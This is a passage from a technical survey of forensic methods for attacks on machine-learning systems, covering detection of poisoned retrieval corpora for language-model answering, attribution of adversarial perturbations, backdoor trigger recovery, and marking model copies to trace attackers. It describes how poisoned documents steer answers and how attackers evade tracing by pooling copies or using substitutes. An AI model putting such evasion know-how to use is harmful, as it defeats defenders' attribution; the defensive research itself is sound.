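*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a defence that runs before the model answers a question. Its output could also help an investigator. TRACE uses the answering model's gradients to measure how strongly each token in the retrieved documents affects the probability that the reply begins with "Yes, the answer is:". Influential words that recur in several documents may be the answer that the attacker wants. In a second pass, TRACE replaces that opening with each of these recurring phrases and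 checks whether influential tokens again recur across documents. If they do, it raises an alarm.

With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised a false alarm for 13% of harmless questions. Clean documents also repeat an answer when it is true, and the false alarm rate was 39% on 17 questions where at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. Chen and colleagues report that TRACE usually detected more attacks than RAGForensics and took less time. However, they used their most sensitive settings for that comparison and didn't give the false alarm rate, so the higher detection rate may come with more false alarms.

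### Accuracy and cost compared

The published figures for these tools measure different things. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin identify texts, TRACE flags a whole set of documents, and RAGCharacter marks individual characters.

| Tool | Access to the answering model | Main test | What it found | What it wrongly flagged | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | none for the judging step | nine attacks, two datasets | at least 99% of texts promoting a false answer, 13–46% of texts causing a refusal | 0–6% of clean candidates | about 2 seconds |
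| RAGOrigin | questions and answers | nine attacks, five datasets | over 99% of planted texts | up to 3% of clean candidates | about 2 seconds, at most $0.0004 |
| TracLLM | answer probabilities | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 89% of planted texts | depends on the number of texts requested | 73 seconds on code files |
| TRACE | gradients | PoisonedRAG, three datasets | 88% of attacks | 13% of harmless questions | 1 to 9 seconds |
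| RAGCharacter | questions and answers | five attacks, two datasets | F1 of 0.69–0.98 | 0–23% of the marked text | about 30 runs per round at most |

The times also come from different machines. Zhang and colleagues ran RAGOrigin on eight graphics processors and report similar times for RAGForensics. Chen and colleagues measured 5 to 17 seconds for RAGForensics. The time for TracLLM comes from Gao and colleagues, who used it on training files, a task it wasn't built for.

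### Why retrieved documents are easier to trace

The model's input contains every retrieved document that could have affected the answer. An operator who logs it has a complete list of candidates, often five or ten. Testing a combination of documents takes one more query to the model, which took about 1.3 seconds in the system used by Zhang and colleagues. At that speed, an investigator could test all 32 combinations of five documents in about 42 seconds and all 1,024 combinations of ten in about 22 minutes. With training data, each combination requires a new training run or an approximation of one.

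Rerunning a query without a suspect document tests the same model that gave the wrong answer, whereas retraining produces a different model. A language model's answers can vary between runs, but the test takes little compute, so an investigator can repeat it until the pattern is clear. The evidence is causal because it shows what the model does when the document is absent.

These advantages depend on the log. Databases change, so a new search may not return the documents that the model originally received. RAGCharacter therefore requires the operator to save the exact input for every answer. RAGOrigin can work from the question and answer alone, and it remained accurate when Zhang and colleagues added ten relevant texts per question to the database after the attack. They did not test what happens if the attacker deletes the planted texts before the investigation, in which case no method could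 rerun the original test without a saved input.

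## Classification and reconstruction experiments: recognising the attack from the input

An evasion attack alters the input and leaves the training data untouched, so the evidence is in the input. Suppose the photograph of the misread stop sign shows no sticker, only a faint pattern spread over its pixels. An investigator can try to recognise the program that produced the pattern, or to separate the photograph into the original image and the attacker's change, called the perturbation. Most of the experiments below date from 2021 to 2023 and use image networks that were small even then, so their accuracies may not apply to current networks.

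### Why attack methods leave different patterns

Most attacks on images start from the gradient $g$, which gives the slope of the loss for each pixel. The attacker wants to raise the loss while keeping the perturbation $\delta$ small, and there are several ways to measure its size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering $\ell_p$ attacks*, write out the best single step under each limit $\varepsilon$:

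$$\delta_\infty=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g),\qquad \delta_2=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \delta_1=\varepsilon\,a$$

Here $a$ is zero except at the pixel with the steepest slope, where it is 1 or −1. A three-pixel image with the gradient (6, −3, 2) shows how different the results look.

| Limit on the change | Perturbation |
|---|---|
| No pixel changes by more than 4 ($\ell_\infty$) | (4, −4, 4) |
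| The $\ell_2$ norm is at most 7 | (6, −3, 2) |
| The changes add up to at most 11 ($\ell_1$) | (11, 0, 0) |

The number of steps also affects the perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the $\ell_\infty$ step once, so almost every pixel moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, which produces a mixture of many values. With eight steps of size 1, for example, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by 8, while a pixel whose gradient changes sign halfway ends up where it started. Carlini-Wagner (CW) and DeepFool look for a change just large enough to cause an error, so the size of the perturbation varies from image to image.

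An attacker who can see only the model's answers cannot compute the gradient. Methods such as NES and ZO-signSGD estimate it by submitting slightly altered copies of the image and comparing the answers, which gives a noisier pattern. Square Attack doesn't use a gradient and searches at random for changes that work.

The gradient also depends on the attacked model, so a perturbation can carry traces of both the method and the model. A random search, however, leaves few traces of the model.

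### DARPA's programme

In July 2020, DARPA invited proposals for its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) programme, which covered attacks on machine learning as well as deepfakes and other falsified media. DARPA's *RED* page describes the aim as recovering an attack's "toolchain", the tools and processes behind it, because this information may help to identify the attacker. According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks*, a news report from the launch, the first phase was to produce algorithms that identify toolchains and the second was to build searchable databases of them. In the long term, DARPA wanted tools that could learn a new attack's signature from very few examples, group related attacks automatically and work at internet scale.

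DARPA also hoped to judge attackers' skill from their tools. A slightly modified public tool would suggest an attacker who can modify existing code, while an attack unlike any known tool might suggest a highly skilled, well-resourced group. The second inference is weak, since an unfamiliar attack may simply be missing from the database. Guitton and Korzak, who research cyberattacks, have argued that sophistication does not necessarily indicate who was responsible. There is also a formal proof that even a correctly identified toolchain does not single out an attacker.

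The U.S. Department of Defense's *RED* (2022) page still listed the programme in May of that year, with Bruce Draper as project lead and the same two aims. The programme's visible results are research papers, including two of the studies below. *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a later monograph by members of the team behind those two studies, brings together the team's methods for altered and generated images. DARPA's page gives no end date or results and doesn't mention a finished database.

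### Recognising the method

The simplest experiments treat attribution as ordinary classification. Researchers attack thousands of images with known methods, label each image with the method and train a network to predict the label. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial Attack Attribution* with FGSM, DeepFool and CW. They ran each method with three settings against three image networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50), on CIFAR-10 and the MNIST handwritten digits.

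In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021), Goebel, Bunk and colleagues used larger photographs from ImageNet. Twelve of their 13 labels were combinations of attack method, settings and attacked network, and the other was for unaltered images. They tried two ways of making the perturbation more visible. The first filters out smooth areas and keeps fine detail. The second counts how often each pair of colour values occurs in neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in an ordinary photograph usually have similar values, and an attack makes dissimilar pairs more common.

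*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) used six labels: PGD, DeepFool, two versions of CW, a small adversarial patch, and unaltered images. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table compares the accuracies with random guessing.

| Study | What the classifier had to name | Images | Accuracy | Chance |
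|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotter and colleagues | method | CIFAR-10 | 50–78% | 33% |
| Dotter and colleagues | method | MNIST | 66–100% | 33% |
| Dotter and colleagues | attacked network | CIFAR-10 | 50–83% | 33% |
| Dotter and colleagues | attacked network | MNIST | 84–100% | 33% |
| Dotter and colleagues | settings | CIFAR-10 | 28–70% | 33% |
| Dotter and colleagues | settings | MNIST | 32–100% | 33% |
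| Goebel and colleagues | method, settings and network together | ImageNet | 77–93% | 8% |
| Souri and colleagues | method, from the image alone | CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 17% |
| Souri and colleagues | method, with an estimated perturbation | CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 17% |
| Souri and colleagues | method, from the image alone | Tiny ImageNet | 59.4% | 17% |
| Souri and colleagues | method, with an estimated perturbation | Tiny ImageNet | 85.5% | 17% |

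Dotter and colleagues call an attack attributable if the classifier does significantly better than chance. Beating chance shows that a signal exists, but a classifier that is right half the time is of little use to an investigator. Accuracy also varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. In one CIFAR-10 test, the classifier recognised 79% of the FGSM images but only 10% of the DeepFool images, far below chance.

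The classifier may also have responded only to the strength of the noise, which an attacker can change at will. Dotter and colleagues tried to check this by comparing images with equally strong noise, but the groups became too unbalanced to support a conclusion. The classifier itself also seems to have a problem, because it could not tell apart three strengths of the $\ell_\infty$ version of FGSM on MNIST, although the strongest was almost seven times the weakest and should be visible against a digit's plain background.

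In experiments by Goebel and colleagues, the best way to prepare the image depended on what the investigator wanted to know. Counting pixel pairs worked best for separating FGSM, PGD and unaltered images, but the plain image worked better for identifying the attacked network. A classifier given only the pair counts attributed 75% of the weakest FGSM attacks on VGG16 to ResNet-50. The classifier that used plain images mislabelled 14% of unaltered photographs as attacks, compared with 6% for the one that used pair counts.

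Souri and colleagues found that a classifier given only the image could not reliably identify the attack, because the perturbation is faint compared with the picture. On CIFAR-10, the classifier recognised only 12% of unaltered images as unaltered. Adding the exact perturbation as a second input raised overall accuracy from 57.5% to 94.2%. An investigator does not have the exact perturbation, so they trained a second network to reconstruct the clean image and subtracted its output from the altered image to estimate the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, this estimate worked as well as the exact perturbation.

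Souri and colleagues trained the reconstruction network and the classifier together, so the reconstruction network also learned to produce differences that help the classifier. On Tiny ImageNet, the classifier recognised 75% of DeepFool images when given the estimated perturbation but only 64% when given the true one. The estimate is therefore useful for identifying the attack method, but it is weaker evidence of exactly how the attacker changed the pixels.

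### Attacks on text

Programs that attack text classifiers differ in how they edit the text. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million successful attacks on classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, or whether it is abusive. One of the original sentences calls the acting in a film "amateurish". One attack program changes the word to "amateirish" and another changes it to "aateurish", and in both cases the classifier then labels the review positive.

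The collection covers twelve attack programs, six datasets and three language models of the time. Classifiers trained on it distinguished attacked from unaltered text with 91.7% accuracy. When they had to choose among 13 labels, one for each program and one for unaltered text, their accuracy was 66.7%. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time, and always naming the most common program would identify about 14% of the attacks. The classifiers used features of the attacked model as well as of the text, so an investigator would need access to that model.

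Asthana and colleagues expect such labels to be useful because many attackers use whichever public tool is most convenient. An operator who finds the same tool behind hundreds of abusive posts could look for other links between the accounts.

Some of these attacks may not have caused an error. A third program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", so the classifier was right to call the new sentence positive. Human readers judged a sample of the attacked texts and found that only about half of those from the sentiment datasets had kept their original meaning in this respect, compared with 81% of those from the abuse datasets. An investigator should therefore check that the output was wrong before looking for the attack method.

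### Inferring the attacker's model

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered image on one model and uses it against another, so they don't need access to the target. An investigator who can identify the first model from the image can narrow down how the attack came about.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, trained 135 models of five architectures and ran seven attack methods on them. The models varied in three further features:

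- the width of the pixel patches that their filters process (3, 5 or 7)
- the activation function, a formula that each unit applies to its input (ReLU, tanh or ELU)
- the share of parameters set to zero (0%, 37.5% or 62.5%)

A small network then predicted these three features from an altered image. The table gives the average accuracy for one architecture on CIFAR-10, with a separate classifier for each attack. Chance accuracy is 33%.

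| Attack | From the image alone | With an estimated perturbation | With the exact perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PGD ($\ell_\infty$) | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| CW | 35% | 64% | 97% |
| ZO-signSGD (queries only) | 42% | 61% | 85% |
| Square Attack ($\ell_\infty$, queries only) | 39% | 44% | 44% |

Perturbations from gradient attacks carry much information about the model because they are computed from its gradient. Square Attack uses no gradient, so its perturbations carry little, even when the exact perturbation is available. The figures are averages over the three features, so the classifier gets the complete description right less often. If it gets each feature right 83% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right about 57% of the time.

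If a company's classifier uses ReLU and the analysis points to tanh, the attacker probably built the attack on a different model, so the company has less reason to suspect that its own model was stolen. A match would be harder to interpret because thousands of models share the same public design.

The tool is also least reliable when attacks transfer easily between models, which is when attackers are most likely to succeed. In a test with 27 versions of one architecture, attacks transferred easily between models that differed only in the share of parameters set to zero, and the classifier often confused those models. Attacks built on ReLU models transferred less well to models with tanh or ELU, and the classifier made few mistakes in telling these models apart. Yao and colleagues explain that attacks transfer well between models with similar gradients, and that similar gradients also leave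 similar traces in the attacked inputs.

A defender can also use the result for repair. Yao and colleagues took transfer attacks that fooled a model every time, then switched to models whose features differed from those of the model the attacker had used. Changing the activation function alone raised accuracy under attack to 50%, and changing all three features raised it to 66%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. However, an attacker who learned of the switch could build new attacks on the new design. The classifier also had more trouble inferring the features of robustly trained models, which tend to have smaller gradients.

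### Methods outside the training set

A standard classifier has no way to answer "none of these". Its last step, the softmax, turns a score $z_k$ for each label into a probability:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the scores. If FGSM, DeepFool and CW score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 might mean the image resembles none of the three, but they give the same probabilities. An investigator who sees only "FGSM, 67%" cannot tell the two cases apart. Dotter and colleagues left out an "unknown" label and acknowledge that real use would require research on unseen attacks.

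Goebel and colleagues tested smaller departures from the training data. They trained on PGD attacks with 8 and 16 steps and included attacks with 12 steps in the test. They estimated the number of steps by averaging the training values, weighted by the classifier's outputs. The typical error (root mean square) was between 3.4 and 4.2 steps. Always answering 12 would give an error of about 3.3 if the three values were equally common, so the estimates were no better than a fixed guess in that case. Their estimates of step size were better than a fixed guess.

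Yao and colleagues tested their model-inference tool on attack methods missing from its training data, and it worked better when the new method resembled a known one. Training on one $\ell_\infty$ gradient attack helped with the others, and the same was true among the $\ell_2$ attacks and between the two methods that estimate gradients from queries. Training on four methods together improved the results on all the others except Square Attack. Such a tool may therefore place a new method in the right family, but only if its training data includes that family.

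### Reconstructing the change and the original image

Reconstruction depends less on a list of known attack methods than classification does. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a network $D$ to turn an altered image $x'$ into an estimate of the original $x$. Subtracting this estimate from $x'$ gives an estimate of the perturbation.

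Ordinary noise removal is not enough. A network trained only to match the original pixels came close to them, but the attacked model gave its output the same label as the true original only 42.8% of the time. The perturbation is so faint that small errors in the pixels can leave its effect in place. Gong and colleagues therefore added a second goal to the training:

$$\min_D\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\|D(x')-x\|_1+\lambda\Big(\text{CE}\big(f(\hat x),f(x)\big)+\text{CE}\big(f(\hat x'),f(x')\big)\Big)\Big]$$

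The first term compares pixels. The other two compare the outputs of a known classifier $f$ using the cross-entropy CE, which is large when two sets of probabilities differ. The restored image is $\hat x=D(x')$, and $\hat x'=x+(x'-\hat x)$ is the original with the estimated perturbation added. The restored image should get the original's label, and the estimated perturbation should cause the same mistake as the real one. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second goal. Gong and colleagues also trained on cropped and mixed images so that the network would not depend on the pattern's position.

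They trained and tested the network on ImageNet photographs attacked with FGSM, PGD and CW. They then tried it on two attacks missing from the training data and on an attacker who knew how the tool worked.

| Method and test | Restored image gets the original's label | Estimated perturbation causes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise removal, known attacks | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Gong and colleagues, known attacks | 85.7% | 80.4% |
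| Gong and colleagues, AutoAttack | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Gong and colleagues, Feature Attack | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Gong and colleagues, attacker who knew the tool | 36.3% | 57.1% |

The AutoAttack result looks better than the result on known attacks, but ordinary noise removal also rose to 84.7% on these images, so they were probably easier to restore. The last row is more worrying, because an attacker who takes the tool into account can leave an investigator with a restored image that usually gets a different label from the original.

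When the method works, the defender learns the image's correct label and which part of the image the attack made the model rely on. Gong and colleagues also compared reconstructed attacks with known ones and found that reconstruction preserved the similarities between attack methods. An investigator could use this to find the attack in a library that most resembles a new one. But in a real case the original image is usually missing, so nobody can measure how accurate the reconstruction is.

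### Recovery with a guarantee

An altered image can be split into an original and a perturbation in many ways. Thaker and colleagues identified assumptions under which a program can still provably find the right class and attack type ($\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$). They assume that the original image is a weighted mixture of training images from its class, and that the perturbation is a mixture of perturbations of one type, computed in advance for training images of that class.

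The second assumption comes from the structure of ReLU networks, which divide the space of images into regions and behave as a linear function within each. The gradients for images in the same region are combinations of a few fixed directions. The perturbation for a new image therefore resembles a mixture of those for training images, if the new image's region contains a training image of the same class. This argument applies most directly to $\ell_2$ attacks, because their perturbation is proportional to the gradient.

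The method stores the training images in a matrix $D_s$ and the precomputed perturbations in a matrix $D_a$. It then solves

$$\min_{c_s,c_a}\;\sum_i\|c_s[i]\|_2+\sum_{i,j}\|c_a[i][j]\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'=D_sc_s+D_ac_a$$

The weights $c_s[i]$ measure how much the training images of class $i$ contribute, and $c_a[i][j]$ measures the contribution of attacks of type $j$ on that class. The sum is smallest when few groups contribute. In the ideal solution, only one class and one attack type remain, which identify the input's class and the type of attack.

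The guarantee depends on a geometric condition, $\gamma<\theta$. The angle $\gamma$ measures the size of the gaps between the stored examples of the correct class and attack type. The angle $\theta$ measures how far the examples of wrong classes and types are from the space that the correct ones span. If the correct examples are dense enough and the wrong ones are far enough away, the solution must identify the correct class and type.

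A network under attack correctly classified an average of 24.3% of photographs of 38 people's faces. The method identified the right person in 96.3% of cases but the right type of attack in only 55.7%, where chance is 33%. On MNIST, it identified the right digit in 82.8% of cases and the right type of attack in 51.9%. For $\ell_1$ attacks on digits, it identified the right type in 36.6% of cases, barely better than chance.

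The method would always have identified the attack type correctly if the condition had held for every image and the program had solved the exact problem. But the program solves an approximate version with only 200 training images per group, so this guarantee does not cover the results. The experiments support using the method to recover the correct label, but give much weaker support for using it to identify the attack.

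Thaker and colleagues also tested three attack methods on MNIST that were missing from the stored perturbations. The program identified the right limit for 79.0% of the $\ell_\infty$ attacks and for 60.4% and 57.8% of the attacks from the two $\ell_2$ methods. These figures are higher than those for known attacks with the same limits. However, the program only had to choose among three limits, which is easier than naming a new method, and none of the new attacks was of the difficult $\ell_1$ type.

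### Recovering a backdoor's trigger to check other models

Reconstruction also works on backdoors, where the change to the input is the trigger. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) starts from a backdoored model and about ten inputs that set off the backdoor. It separates each input into a clean image and a trigger, then uses the triggers to build a scanner for the same type of backdoor in other models.

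Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse work without any attack samples. They search for a trigger that would turn clean images into a chosen class $y_t$:

$$\min_{m,t}\;L\big(M((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot t),\,y_t\big)+\sigma\sum m$$

Here $M$ is the model, $t$ is a pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how much the pattern replaces each pixel of the image $x$. The last term, weighted by $\sigma$, keeps the mask small. If a very small mask is enough to change the model's answers, the scanner reports a backdoor. This works for a sticker but not for a trigger that changes the colours of a whole photograph, because the mask would have to cover the whole image.

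BEAGLE uses attack samples to build searches for triggers. It alternates between refining its estimates of the clean image and the trigger, since a better estimate of one helps improve the other. This requires about 100 clean images per model and a separate network that generates realistic images. BEAGLE then describes each trigger as either a patch or a transformation of the whole image, groups similar triggers and sets up a search for each group.

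Cheng and colleagues compared scanners on five types of backdoor. Each test used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, so random guessing would be right half the time and each model counts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

| Scanner | Patch, all classes | Patch, one class | Nashville colour filter | Toaster colour filter | Slight warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
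| ABS | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, adjusted for filters | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Recovered triggers, applied directly | 60% | 55% | 83% | 80% | 58% |
| BEAGLE | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

Applying the recovered triggers directly to other models failed for patches because each model's patch had its own shape, colour and position. BEAGLE did better by searching for the general type of patch. In the wider evaluation, across ten attacks and 2,532 models, BEAGLE's recovered triggers worked 96% of the time, compared with 45% for those from Februus, an earlier tool. The models correctly classified all of BEAGLE's restored images, compared with 38% of those from Februus.

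A company that has caught a few attacks can therefore help others check their models, including those nobody has attacked yet. BEAGLE doesn't examine the training data, so it cannot identify which files planted the backdoor. An investigator who has recovered a yellow sticker could search the training photographs for it, but this would miss clean-label attacks that hide the trigger during training. Cheng and colleagues also note that some backdoors occur naturally in models nobody has tampered with, so an alarm from the scanner doesn't prove an attack.

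## Marked model copies: tracing an adversarial example to one user

Attack programs leave patterns in an image by accident, and these patterns may not be distinctive. A company that distributes a model can instead plant evidence in advance by giving each customer a slightly different copy. An adversarial example made on one copy then carries a trace of that copy.

Suppose a company sells its road-sign classifier to ten car makers, and one of them wants to fool the others' cars. Finding an adversarial example can take around 10,000 queries. The attacker can't run these on a rival's car, so it uses its own copy to find a pattern that fools the classifier, then puts that pattern on a real stop sign. If all ten copies are identical, the pattern works on every car and doesn't reveal which copy the attacker used.

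Giving buyers different copies of a model began as a defence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, varied the copies so that an attack on one would seldom work on another. In their best result on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, only 0.1% of the adversarial examples made with one attack also worked on a second copy. They suggested tracing as a further use. In the earlier *Sitatapatra* (2019) experiments, copies had different secret keys, and a simple classifier could often identify which copy an adversarial example came from.

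### Blanked pixels

In *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023) mark each copy by making it ignore certain parts of the image. In their published code, each copy sets 100 randomly chosen colour values to zero before it processes an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so the copy loses about 3% of them. The owner then retrains only the first layers of each copy, and all copies share the rest of the network.

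A blanked value cannot affect the copy's answer, so its gradient is zero and changing it does not help an attack. If an altered image differs from the original almost everywhere except at copy 7's blanked positions, the attacker probably used copy 7. Attacks that estimate the gradient from queries are noisy, so they still change these positions slightly.

When the original image $x$ is available, the code gives copy $i$ the score

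$$S_i=\sum_{j\in B_i}|x'_j-x_j|+\lambda\,L\big(f_i(x'),y\big)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $B_i$ is the set of blanked positions, $f_i$ is the copy and $y$ is the correct label. The copy with the lowest score is the suspect. The second term favours a copy that still gives the correct label a fairly high probability. This makes sense if the attack stops as soon as it succeeds, because the attacker's copy is then only just wrong. The code clears any copy that reads the altered image correctly, so an attacker could escape by finding an image that fools other copies but not their own.

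Without the original, the investigator cannot measure the changes. The code instead runs each copy with its own blanked positions and with those of every other copy, and compares the copy's confidence in its answers. A copy whose confidence is unusually low with its own positions gets a low score. This version still requires the correct label, which a person can usually supply.

### A second network that attracts the attack

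Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, add a small network, the tracer, to each copy:

$$M_i(x)=C(x)+\alpha\,T_i(x)$$

Every copy has the same main classifier $C$, and copy $i$ adds its own tracer $T_i$, weighted by $\alpha$. Fang and colleagues train the tracer so that slight noise in the image sharply changes the tracer's output. An attack that uses the easiest way to change the copy's answer therefore tends to exploit the tracer.

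The tracers differ only in the order of their outputs. In copy 7, one output might add to the score for "speed limit", while in copy 2 the same output adds to the score for "yield". A pattern that exploits copy 7's tracer therefore has a different effect on copy 2. No two orders may match in more than one place, so the owner can make at most 90 copies for ten classes and 1,806 for the 43 classes in GTSRB. The owner can make more by scrambling the image before it reaches the tracer.

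The special training is essential. When Fang and colleagues used five randomly initialised tracers instead, they traced only 15% to 33% of the examples, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The investigator runs the altered image through every tracer and ranks the copies by their tracer's score for the wrong label minus its score for the correct one. The copy with the largest difference is the suspect. In the following invented example, the main classifier gives the altered stop sign 0.50 for "stop" and 0.48 for "speed limit", and $\alpha$ is 0.15. The last column shows the copy's final score for "speed limit" minus its final score for "stop".

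| Copy | Tracer: "speed limit" | Tracer: "stop" | Difference | Final lead of "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The image fools all four copies, but it fools copy 7 far more strongly, so copy 7 is the main suspect. The final lead is always $-0.02$ plus $0.15$ times the difference. Because the copies share the main classifier, ranking the tracers gives the same order as ranking the copies by how strongly the image fools them.

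For copies with blanked pixels, however, a higher loss makes a copy less suspect. Each copy's score is the total change at its blanked positions plus its weighted loss, and the copy with the lowest score is the suspect. Suppose the changes add up to 0.3 for copy 7 and 1.8 for copy 2, with losses of 2.4 and 2.1. With the code's suggested weight of 0.9, copy 7 scores 2.46 and copy 2 scores 3.69. Copy 7 is again the suspect, but only because its blanked pixels hardly changed, since its higher loss raises its score slightly.

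### Accuracy of the tracing and its cost

Fang and colleagues tested five copies with four attacks that need only the model's final label. They made 1,000 adversarial examples for each combination of attack, network and dataset. Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024) tested the blanked-pixel method with ten copies and two attacks in *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, a student project that Minhao Cheng supervised. Their copies blank about half of all values, far more than the 100 in the original code. The table gives the range across attacks, with $\alpha$ set to 0.15 for the tracers.

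| Method | Images | Network | Traced correctly | Ordinary accuracy, unmarked | Ordinary accuracy, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracer | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 96–98% | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| Tracer | CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 90–98% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Tracer | GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 95–97% | 96.2% | 95.7% |
| Tracer | GTSRB | VGG16 | 94–96% | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| Tracer | mini-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 93–96% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
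| Tracer | mini-ImageNet | VGG19 | 91–93% | 75.8% | 75.7% |
| Blanked pixels | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91–96% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| Blanked pixels | CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 94–96% | 91.0% | 80.9% |
| Blanked pixels | GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 95–97% | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Blanked pixels | GTSRB | VGG16 | 92–97% | 97.9% | 94.3% |

The tracer lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Blanking half the image lowers it more, by up to ten points for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Using a weaker tracer improves ordinary accuracy only slightly and makes tracing less reliable. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the lowest tracing accuracy was 70%.

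The tracer's results are inflated because many of the examples fooled only the copy they came from. These examples could not have harmed another customer, and they are trivial to trace because only one copy misclassifies them. With the HopSkipJump attack, 892 of 1,000 examples fooled only their source copy. Fang and colleagues traced all of these, but only 75% of the other 108. With the QEBA attack, they traced 94% of the 342 examples that fooled at least one other copy. Hu and colleagues counted only examples that fooled another copy, so their figures come from a harder test.

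Both teams also used few copies. With ten copies, Fang and colleagues still traced 94% to 99% of examples made on ResNet networks, but a real product may have thousands of users. If every other copy independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of outscoring the attacker's copy, the attacker's copy would rank first 99% of the time among ten copies, but only 37% of the time among 1,000.

### Users who pool their copies

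An attacker can work with other customers or, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out, buy several copies under different names. Fang and colleagues altered an image to attack two copies in turn until it fooled both, and tracing accuracy fell from 98% to 50%. The two tracers partly cancel each other, so the attack has to exploit the main classifier, which carries no mark.

It recovered to 97.5% when they gave each copy its own main classifier, trained so that its gradients pointed in a different direction. Attacks on two copies then tend to fail on the others. However, this countermeasure gives up one of the method's main advantages, training the main classifier only once. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that the computation needed to jointly train models to differ from one another grows with the square of the number of models. The earlier projects they cite produced two and six models, and Fang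 and colleagues trained six.

Hu and colleagues kept a single shared network and changed the marks instead. If two attackers each make an altered image and average the two, the pixels that both copies blank stay nearly unchanged. Each copy blanks a random half of the values, so any two copies have about a quarter of the values blanked in common. The investigator measures the change at each pair's shared positions and accuses the pair with the least change. Across the datasets and networks, this identified both attackers in 56% to 67% of cases for one attack and 73% to 85% for the other, averaged over six ways of combining the images. Random guessing among 45 pairs would be right 2% of the time. But the investigator needs the original image and must know how many attackers there were.

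Pooling copies can also cause a trace to identify an innocent user. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) found that averaging several users' marked recordings can produce the mark of a user outside the group. The study covers audio files, not models, but an owner of marked models should test for the same failure.

Other recent work on pooling deals with tracing a leaked model to the customer who leaked it, and does not trace adversarial examples. The investigator can query the leaked model, which gives much more evidence than one altered image. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) gives each of 2,048 copies a random selection of about 500 secret fingerprints, and reports near-perfect detection when three holders combine their copies. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that ordinary marks could identify a single leaker but failed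 against groups, while marks trained on simulated groups did much better. The method in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) aims to prevent pooling by making any combined model unusable.

### Substitute models, stolen copies and shared services

An attacker can avoid the marks with a transfer attack, built on a substitute model trained on public traffic-sign photographs. The image then contains no trace of any customer's copy, but an owner following Fang and colleagues' rule would still accuse a customer, because some tracer always has the largest difference. The owner could require a minimum difference before accusing anyone. Such a threshold might work, since the copy used in an attack scored clearly differently from the other copies in the tests, but Fang and colleagues did not try one on attacks made without a customer's copy.

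The attacker could also train the substitute on copy 7's answers. This would probably transfer little of the mark, because customers see only the final label and the tracer seldom changes that label on ordinary images. *DeepTracer* (2025) describes a way to recognise a stolen model using test images that each combine four of the model's ordinary classes. This would help an investigator who had found the substitute, but not one who had only the altered stop sign.

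Both marking methods assume that customers can query their copy but cannot read its parameters. Someone who extracted the parameters could remove the tracer and attack only the main classifier.

A correct trace identifies only the copy used in the attack. If that copy was stolen, the trace leads to the customer it was stolen from, so an attacker could also use a stolen copy to frame that customer. Cheng, Min and colleagues therefore describe their goal as finding the first compromised copy. The model's owner then has to find out who had access to that copy.

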